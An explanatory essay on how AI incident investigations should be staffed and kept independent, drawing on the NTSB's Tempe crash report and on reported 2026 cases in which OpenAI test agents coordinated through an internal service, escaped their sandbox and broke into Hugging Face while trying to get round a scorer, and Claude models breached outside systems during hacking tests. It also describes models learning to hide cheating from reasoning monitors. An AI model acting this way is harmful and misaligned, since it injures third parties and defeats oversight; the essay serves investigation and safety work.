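# Who should investigate AI incidents, and how investigations are kept independent of product teams

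## What an AI incident investigation does, and who could carry one out

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm, or in which the system seriously oversteps the limits its makers intended. A near miss is an incident that harms nobody. Investigators establish what happened, explain why, and recommend changes. In many countries, specialist bodies have done this for air and rail accidents for decades, but AI incidents have no equally established investigator. The question of who should investigate them became a practical one in July 2026, when AI models being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems.

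AI incidents vary widely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) opens with a $25.6 million financial scam that involved general-purpose AI systems, and with attackers who used such systems to help plan bombings. A wrong answer from a customer-service chatbot can also be an incident if it causes someone to lose money.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, limits incidents to events that cause actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses separately, as "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,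 2026) finds the same division among other definitions now in use. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm" events. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, mostly requires harm but makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

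The wider definition is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because a near miss and a disaster can have the same causes, and the difference between them may be luck.

### Investigation and the work around it

Suppose a clothing retailer puts a support chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can return a coat she bought in a sale, and the chatbot tells her she has 60 days. The retailer's limit for sale goods is 14 days. She sends the coat back in the fifth week, and the retailer refuses a refund. Because the OECD definition counts financial loss as harm to property, this is an incident by any of the broad definitions above. If an employee had noticed the mistake and written to her in the first week, it would have been a near miss.

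The retailer's first job is incident response, which means detecting the problem, stopping it and repairing the damage. The support manager asks whether the chatbot is still giving this answer, how to switch it off, and which other customers need a correction. She can do all of that in an afternoon without learning why the chatbot was wrong. An investigator asks what the chatbot told people, how many people it told, why it gave that answer, and why nobody at the company noticed for five weeks.

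Evaluation before release is more general and measures how often the chatbot answers refund questions correctly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that such tests cover the failures testers anticipated, under controlled conditions. If nobody wrote a test question about sale goods, the retailer can learn very little about the coat from a high score.

An auditor compares practice with a standard, or with the company's own claims. For example, an auditor might check whether the retailer reviews the chatbot's source documents every month, as its policy promises. This can be worth checking even if nothing has gone wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, did similar work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,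 using only the report itself. Reading a report is a reasonable way to test its argument, but it isn't enough to reconstruct an event. METR does both kinds of work side by side. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR study of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026, as separate from METR's probe into that year's hacking incidents.

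Finally, a court might have to decide whether the retailer must honour the chatbot's promise, and whether the firm that supplied the chatbot owes the retailer anything. The court could rule for the customer because of what the chatbot told her, without establishing what caused the error. An investigator would look for that cause, and could explain it in full without deciding who pays. The two inquiries can also interfere with each other, since an employee who expects to be blamed has a good reason to tell an investigator less.

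### Facts, causes and recommendations

An investigator first establishes what happened, in order, and notes the limits of what is known. For the retailer, this means collecting the transcripts (the stored records of what customers typed and what the chatbot answered), identifying the version of the returns policy that the chatbot was using, and counting the affected customers. The investigator then explains why the incident happened and recommends changes based on that explanation.

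METR proposed a similar sequence for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish first which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then ask whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with its causes. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

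An incident may not have a single "root cause". Suppose the retailer's investigator finds that the company shortened the return period for sale goods in March, then launched the chatbot in April with an older copy of the policy. The launch tests had no question about sale goods. In the first week a support worker reported a wrong answer, but her message went into a queue that the chatbot team did not read. The customer's loss depended on all three problems. With the current policy, the chatbot would probably have answered correctly. A test question on sale goods would have exposed the error before launch, and a team that read the queue could have corrected it before the customer posted her coat.

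An investigator who is looking for one root cause will tend to pick one of the contributing conditions and stop. That choice also determines who has to change. If the investigator names the outdated document as the cause, the company replaces the document, and the next change of policy can go wrong in the same way. METR's use of "root cause" is defensible, since it means looking past what an agent did to the training that produced the behaviour, but the singular encourages investigators to stop at one cause. Investigators should list the conditions and also weigh them, because some are much easier to fix than others, and some will contribute to many future incidents while others will not recur.

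### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case so far is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It ran them as agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, inside an environment meant to have no connection to the open internet. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

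The agents found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal software service, then used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied private code and data.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving messages for one another; some reach the internet |
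| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service, rebuild it, and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
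| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

OpenAI ran the main inquiry, and the security firm CrowdStrike advised it and helped validate key findings. OpenAI also invited METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises for that study, under an agreed scope, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

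Their work also changed the accepted account of why the attack happened. In July The Decoder had described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to generate valid answers. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The expectation was wrong; as the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The correction matters because a company that believed the first account might have secured its answer keys and assumed that this solved the problem.

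The events of 5 to 8 July show how an organisation can respond to an incident before understanding it. OpenAI's staff dealt competently with the immediate fault. They took the damaged service offline, preserved its storage, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. But, as OpenAI acknowledges, its incident response leaders did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. Within a day, agents were back on the internet by another route.

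This incident also had several causes. Many of the agents that turned to cheating had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent. The agents shared a service that did not keep their activity separate and had flaws its developer did not know about. Monitoring of the models' written reasoning focused on other kinds of work, and the June alert did not stop the test. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but it is the company's own estimate, and the scope of the METR and Redwood study did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

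### The candidates

Seven kinds of investigator come up repeatedly. "Product team" here means the people who built, trained, tested or released the system, including a research team whose model never reached the public.

| Who | What they know | What they have at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product team | How the system works, what changed recently, where the records are | Their own decisions are among the possible causes, and a long inquiry delays their work |
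| Central safety or security team | The company's controls, and earlier incidents in other products | Their own monitoring may have failed, and they share an employer with the product team |
| Internal audit or board committee | The company's rules and lines of responsibility, though usually less of the engineering | The company's reputation, and their own record of oversight |
| Hired law or forensic firm | How to preserve evidence and trace an intrusion, or where the company is legally exposed | The client's fee and future business; lawyers also owe the client loyalty |
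| Nonprofit evaluator | How AI models behave, often across several companies | Continued access to those companies |
| Regulator | The law, and reports from many companies | Its own rules or earlier decisions may have contributed |
| Standing investigation board | Methods of investigation, carried over from case to case | Its reputation for accuracy, and its budget; it has little interest in any one product |

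OpenAI used several of these at once. Its outside lawyers retained CrowdStrike, and the company put the investigation through its existing safety governance, which includes an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

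Outsiders can learn more when a company gives them more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A standing board for AI incidents is still a proposal in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that a bipartisan bill would create one for both cyber and AI incidents.

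The table omits the injured party, whose role was important in July. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed the connection only when the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face also published its account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged Hugging Face's account more technical than OpenAI's, with code and system evidence that OpenAI's lacked. But a victim also has an interest in compensation and in showing that its own defences were reasonable, and it cannot see what happened inside the other company.

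No place in the table guarantees training in human factors either, the discipline that studies how attention, workload, tools and organisation affect people's performance. Yet some of the most important events in the chronology were human decisions. On 27 June, for example, someone on call looked at an alert, connected it to a test already under way, and advised that the test could continue.

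## Whether investigators need human factors expertise

OpenAI has published what its on-call staff advised on 27 June, but not why the advice seemed reasonable to them. Human factors investigators look for such reasons. They assume that most people at work are trying to do their jobs, so a decision that looks careless afterwards probably made some sense at the time. They try to reconstruct how the event looked to the person who made the decision, then ask who or what created the conditions that person faced.

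Suppose the clothing retailer also pays an employee to read a daily sample of the chatbot's conversations. She read the one about the coat in the first week and marked it as satisfactory. An engineer might record this as a reviewer's mistake and move on, but a human factors investigator would sit at her desk and open the conversation on her screen. The screen shows the chatbot's answer but not the returns policy, which is in another program. She has 200 conversations to read before lunch, nearly all of them fine, and her instructions are to look for rude replies. Most people in her place would have passed the coat conversation too, so replacing her with someone more careful would achieve little.

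The investigator then works up through the organisation, asking who chose the figure of 200, whether anyone told the reviewers that the policy on sale goods had changed in March, and whether the reviewers had complained about the screen and, if so, what came of it. The answers are mostly in rotas, training material, old emails and interviews, with very few in the chatbot's transcripts.

Checklists help investigators keep looking for higher-level causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one that the aviation industry uses, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels.

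| HFACS level | What belongs there | In the case of the coat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe acts | What the person closest to the event did, such as a slip in a practised skill | The reviewer passes a wrong answer |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The surroundings and state in which the person was working | The policy is not on her screen, and she has 200 conversations to read before lunch |
| Unsafe supervision | How managers planned and oversaw the work | Her manager sets the quota and never checks her decisions |
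| Organisational influences | The company's processes, resources and priorities | The company has no procedure for telling the chatbot's staff about a change of policy |

The checklist's main benefit is that it makes gaps obvious. An investigator who has filled in only the top row can see that she hasn't finished. The checklist doesn't show which condition mattered most, and two investigators might put the same fact in different rows.

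### The Tempe investigation

The most useful example for AI is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and by regulation it does not assign blame. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, driven by experimental software, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB sent investigators to examine the road and vehicle, the company's operations, the onboard recorders and human performance.

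The car recorded both the software's data and a video of the operator, so the last six seconds of each can be compared.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Still looking down |
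| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
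| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It therefore had no record of her steady movement across the road, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the lane as a car or bicycle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's design at the time did not count crossing outside a crosswalk as one of a pedestrian's possible goals.

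Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

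Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, Volvo's system avoided her 17 times and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph the other three times.

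The investigators also found a simple explanation for the operator's part. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB measured her gaze from the video and found that she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She had told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contained no sign that she was using it then.

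The human performance investigators also ruled out other explanations. They reconstructed three days of the operator's shifts and opportunities for sleep and found no evidence of fatigue. They then asked whether an attentive person could have avoided the crash. The dashcam footage was misleading on this question. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see far better than the camera had. A police officer driving slowly towards a colleague in similar dark clothing saw the colleague from 637 feet away. Allowing for a bend in the road, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the collision.

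The NTSB also asked why the operator had stopped watching, and drew on research into "automation complacency". People who supervise an automated system tend to monitor it poorly, and they are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Researchers have found this effect in simulated industrial plants and among air traffic controllers. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures.

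She chose to play a television show although Uber's rules forbade using a phone, and the NTSB described her distraction as deliberate. But she was not the only operator to break the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 who had done so, even though its managers seldom checked the videos, so the rule wasn't controlling the risk.

Uber had also made the problem worse. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and the change let it run more cars. The operator had more to do and no colleague to notice the phone. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of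 2017. Uber's group had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies for practice, but its software made no allowance for such people. The company therefore knew about the hazard and relied on an operator it rarely supervised to deal with it.

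### What a software-only inquiry would have missed

An inquiry limited to the software could still have produced an impressive report covering the discarded positions, the missing goal, the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo systems. It could also have included evidence that the repair worked. Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

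But experimental software has other undiscovered faults. If Uber had changed only the code, the next fault would have appeared in a car with one under-supervised person at the wheel. An inquiry into the software alone would not have examined how a reliable system affected the operator's attention, the decision to remove the second operator, the recordings nobody watched or the absence of a safety manager. Uber addressed all of these after the crash by going back to two operators, installing cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and setting up a separate safety department under someone with long experience in the field.

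The investigation could just as easily have stopped at the phone, and the NTSB came close to this in its formal conclusion. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because of her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, followed by the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's oversight of testing. This order is hard to reconcile with the view that people are very poor at monitoring automation. If almost anyone in that seat would eventually have stopped paying attention, the decision to depend on one unsupervised person deserves at least as much emphasis as the operator's lapse. The recommendations are a better guide to what the investigation achieved. All six went to institutions: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the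 association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

### Should human factors expertise be a requirement?

The argument for requiring this expertise has three premises:

1. People's decisions contribute to most serious AI incidents.
2. Investigators without human factors training tend to stop at "operator error" or "bug".
3. Engineers cannot easily supply what is missing.

If all of these are true, an inquiry into a serious AI incident should include someone with the training.

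People's decisions can matter even in incidents that seem purely technical. Ezell and colleagues discuss an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had caused the flattery in combination. An investigator would learn little about that mechanism by asking the engineers about fatigue. But people decided to release the update, and it would be worth knowing what information they had when they did.

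The premise is only useful if it refers to decisions that better working conditions could improve, such as how someone reads an alert, approves a release or hands over to the next shift. Otherwise it is true of any fault by definition, since people build every AI system. In the narrower form it clearly holds for Tempe, and probably for many incidents in which a company relied on staff to notice a problem and step in. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It is hard to check whether the premise holds for most incidents because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's several classification schemes to the whole collection.

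It is plausible that untrained investigators stop too early, but Tempe is weak evidence for it. The case is a good example of what a mixed team can find, but it can't tell us what a team of engineers would have missed. A thoughtful engineer might well have asked why the passenger seat was empty. A proper test would give the same case file to investigators with and without training and compare the causes they identified. Better still, it would track whose recommendations prevented more incidents. Hospitals and transport agencies are natural places for such a test because they investigate many similar events. The size of the benefit is uncertain from the Tempe report alone.

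OpenAI's account of the July incident shows a milder form of the problem. The company traced the agents' behaviour back through training and found, for instance, that it had rewarded an agent that gave itself full control of a machine to change the time on a social media post. The account has no comparable analysis of why staff acted as they did. It records the advice of 27 June without explaining it. OpenAI says that the report is about technical lessons and that a separate review of its response processes is continuing.

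A short course could prepare engineers to fill much of this gap. In two days an engineer can learn to reconstruct what a colleague saw, ask open questions, and work through the four levels of HFACS. Such a course may be the best value of any measure discussed here. It would not teach an engineer to measure attention from a video, or cover the research on monitoring well enough for the engineer to recognise that a more reliable system can make its supervisor less reliable. Interviewing also takes practice, particularly when the witness fears for her job.

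A harder objection is that human factors specialists may not understand machine learning. Someone who has spent 20 years on cockpit accidents might not see why it matters that AI agents are leaving messages for one another, and so could not judge whether a member of staff should have been alarmed. They might blame stress or poor displays when the real cause was a gap in everyone's technical understanding. This is a good reason not to put such a specialist in sole charge, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. The NTSB dealt with the same difficulty by putting several disciplines on one team.

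Cost matters most for small incidents. A specialist would charge the retailer many times the price of the coat, and a sensible manager with a checklist could investigate well enough. A specialist would add little to the cost of investigating an incident like the one in July, for which OpenAI brought in teams from across the company as well as outside lawyers and security consultants.

It would therefore be reasonable to require human factors expertise on the team rather than from each investigator. The requirement would cover serious incidents, and near misses that could have been serious, where a company relied on someone to monitor, approve or respond. Short training should be enough for everything else.

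### OpenAI's early warnings, May to July 2026

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem three times before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, which is surely right. But the signals that mattered were hard to pick out at the time, because staff came across them during ordinary work, along with an unknown number that turned out to mean nothing, and without the hindsight that a reader of the chronology has.

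Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what it did next. A human factors specialist would first ask what the team's job was, because that could affect how it interpreted what it saw. Researchers studying how a model solves problems might have found the messages interesting or even clever, while security staff might have seen a breach. The specialist would also ask whether the team had an obvious place to report what it saw. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its established categories of safety or security incident. If the reporting form had no suitable box, the team could easily have mentioned the behaviour only in a chat message between colleagues.

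The 27 June alert was for port sweeping, which means testing many network connections to find an open one. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using an internal software service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This was good technical work, but the advice was to let the test run.

The nature of the test may have been part of the reason, because in a test of hacking everyone expected to see hacking. A responder who asked "what is causing this alert?" would have had a satisfying answer within minutes. The more important question was whether the agents were still inside the limits of the test, and an explanation for the alert doesn't settle that. To find out whether this is what happened, the specialist would ask:

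- What did the alert display, and did it look any different from alerts that earlier hacking tests had set off?
- How many other alerts was the person handling? 27 June was a Saturday, so who else was available?
- Did the person have the authority to stop the test, or only to advise the people running it?
- What would stopping have cost, and who would have complained?
- If the person was unsure, did the procedure favour stopping or continuing?

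Late on 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity took down the internal service. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account on it and add-ons that could run commands. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know at the time that the message board existed or what the messages meant.

Yet the responders of 27 June had apparently identified the message board eight days earlier. If OpenAI is describing what they understood at the time, rather than what it pieced together afterwards, then the responders knew the crucial fact and the company's leaders did not. That would change the lesson considerably, because better monitoring helps a company gather information but does little to get it beyond the people on duty.

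The specialist would therefore trace the finding of 27 June from person to person. They would ask where the responders recorded it and under what title, because someone reading a ticket headed "service outage" might ask about the service without thinking to ask about the agents. They would ask whether the people who came in on 5 July, the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, knew about the earlier case. They would also ask who approved the restart of testing on 7 July, and what that person had heard about the previous ten days.

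These questions were still open when OpenAI published its report in August 2026. The study by METR and Redwood Research could not answer them either, because it did not cover OpenAI's own response. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies preserve records of how they oversee a system and how staff escalate problems, as well as records of the system itself. For the events of May to July, records of oversight and escalation would probably be more informative than many more logs of agent activity.

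OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It also plans to define who may stop a test and who may approve its restart. These are good changes because staff now need a reason to continue, whereas previously someone apparently needed a reason to stop.

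The weak point is the research on monitoring that the NTSB relied on. If nearly every alert turns out to be harmless, staff will learn to find harmless explanations quickly, and on 27 June a convincing one was available. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who sort them. A human factors specialist could test the new rule before the next emergency, for example by planting a few realistic alerts among the routine ones and counting how many the staff dismiss within half an hour.

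### Applying the same methods to an AI agent

Investigators might examine AI agents in the same way as people, since agents also pursue tasks, use tools and leave a written trail of reasoning. Ezell and colleagues developed a framework for this, based on human factors methods. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

System factors are the choices that developers make before anyone gives the agent a task. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's default instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and users). Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, a change to its system prompt led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa during unrelated conversations.

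Contextual factors are specific to the situation: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach. For example, a customer-support agent might normally look up a shopper's order before giving advice. If the order system limits requests, the agent may sometimes fail to retrieve the order and give generic advice instead. The model is the same in both cases, so an investigator who examined only the model would not find what caused the difference.

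Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as products of the other two groups. For example, a programming agent may fail to fix a bug because it misread the problem, which may have happened because the scaffolding passed on only some of the error messages. Tracing the agent's error to its scaffolding is like tracing a reviewer's mistake to the reviewer's screen.

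Investigators need records to test the hypotheses that the framework produces. Ezell and colleagues call for three kinds of information: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. The documentation is most relevant to system factors because it should include the system prompt and an account of the training. Information about the tools and the user's instructions helps investigators identify contextual factors. To find a cognitive error, they need the activity logs, ideally with the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts. Public incident databases usually lack this material because companies often regard it as sensitive.

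The July incident fits the framework fairly well. The system factors include the research model's trained persistence, its training in collaboration, and the rewards it sometimes received for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. The shared service and the apparently impossible tasks are part of the context. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating was a cognitive error.

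The on-call decision of 27 June has no obvious place in any of the three groups. HFACS has whole levels for supervision and organisation, whereas the newer agent framework mainly covers the agent and what surrounds it. An investigator who used only the agent framework could produce a thorough account of the July incident and never ask why the test was still running. The two are best used together, with HFACS for the staff and the agent framework for the agents.

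### Where the analogy fails

Investigators should not treat an agent's written reasoning as a witness statement, even though it looks like one. A witness describes what she remembers, and although she can be wrong or dishonest, investigators can go back and ask her what she meant. A chain of thought is text that the model generated during the task. If an investigator questions the model a week later, it will generate new text, and its only information about the event will come from the records the investigator supplies.

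A model's reasoning can still be excellent evidence. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat was plain from its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. But the value of this evidence depends on how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide undesirable behaviour. An innocent-looking chain of thought from such a model would be very little evidence that it had behaved well. Investigators therefore have to know the model's training history, and a background in interviewing people doesn't help with that.

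Investigators of agents can often run the same model on the same task again, change one condition, and repeat the run hundreds of times. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB could not put the same operator back in the same car without her phone to see whether she braked, so it had to rely on simulations, a police re-enactment and general research about attention.

OpenAI did this after the July incident. It built a new test of how often a model would attack systems outside the limits of its task. In early experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the sparser instructions OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also compared agents that were allowed different amounts of reasoning, and those allowed more were more likely to join the message board. These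 experiments give much stronger evidence about causes than an investigator's judgement of which factor seemed important, and a human factors investigator can rarely get similar evidence.

But such experiments are easy to get wrong. The same model can act differently on two identical runs, so a handful of repetitions may prove nothing. A rebuilt environment may lack the flaw that mattered. In July the agents also influenced one another through the messages they happened to find, so rerunning a single agent would leave out much of what happened. Someone with machine-learning experience has to decide what to hold constant, how many runs are enough, and whether a difference of a few per cent is real. OpenAI's result also doesn't explain why the company chose to run the test with the sparser instructions. To find that out, an investigator would have to interview the people who made that choice.

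## How the quality of the records limits the findings

Suppose the clothing retailer deletes chatbot conversations after 30 days. The customer returns her coat in the fifth week, the retailer refuses the refund, and she complains. By then the conversation is gone. An investigator can ask the chatbot about sale goods now, but if someone has since corrected the returns policy, the chatbot will answer correctly, and the investigator can't tell whether it ever gave the wrong answer.

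Better interviewing or a longer checklist would not bring the conversation back. What an investigator can conclude depends on five properties of the evidence:

- Completeness: the investigator has all the records that bear on the event. The deleted conversation is a failure of completeness.
- Integrity: nobody has altered the records, by accident or on purpose. This fails if an employee tidies up the chatbot's answer before forwarding it.
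- Representativeness: the records the investigator examined resemble the ones she did not. This fails if she reads only conversations that led to complaints and concludes that the chatbot is usually wrong.
- Reproducibility: the investigator can make the same failure happen again under the same conditions. This fails once the retailer has replaced the old policy without keeping a copy.
- Context: the investigator knows enough about the circumstances to understand a record. A promise of 60 days looks fine to someone who doesn't know that the coat was on sale.

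An archive can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, it might be complete but contain falsified entries, or be genuine but make no sense to an outsider.

An investigation of an AI incident may need six kinds of record, and a company can easily lose any of them.

| Record | What it can show | How investigators lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | What the model received, wrote and did | The company deletes them on a schedule, or a crash wipes the most recent part |
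| Model version | Whether the same model would fail again | The company updates, retires or locks away the model |
| System instructions | What the developer told the model to do | Staff edit the text without saving the old version |
| Tool logs | What the model's actions did to other systems | Another company holds them, or newer entries overwrite them |
| Training data | Where the behaviour may have come from | Nobody recorded which data went into which version |
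| Staff messages | What people knew, and when | Chat software deletes them, or the discussion took place by phone |

Saved copies of the system instructions take up almost no space, so there is little excuse for losing them.

Repairing a fault can destroy the evidence of it. On 6 July 2026 OpenAI installed a fresh copy of the internal service that its agents had been misusing, which erased the messages the agents had left there. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date and no messages from the ten days leading up to it. For that period they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

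### The sessions that Anthropic missed

It is hard to check whether records are complete because a missing record usually leaves no sign. Anthropic discovered this in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first results of Anthropic's review of 141,006 test sessions in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, identified three incidents on the second, and published its account on 30 July. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment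 built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. In six sessions, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed, so the break-ins might never have been discovered without the transcripts.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of sessions that also had internet access and that the July review had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. On 9 September Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the agents had missed the set. The explanation is believable, and speed mattered to the organisations that needed warning. But an investigator would also want to know what the missed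 sessions had in common, because the search could have missed others for the same reason.

The fourth incident showed that the problem went back at least three months further than Anthropic had thought in July, when it dated the earliest incidents to April. It also had an unusual cause. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test's set-up prevented it from quitting. After that failed, it went out to the internet and broke into someone else's system. An investigator who knew only about the three incidents known in July would have had little reason to recommend a working way to quit, though it is an easy safeguard to add.

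Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July, including tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

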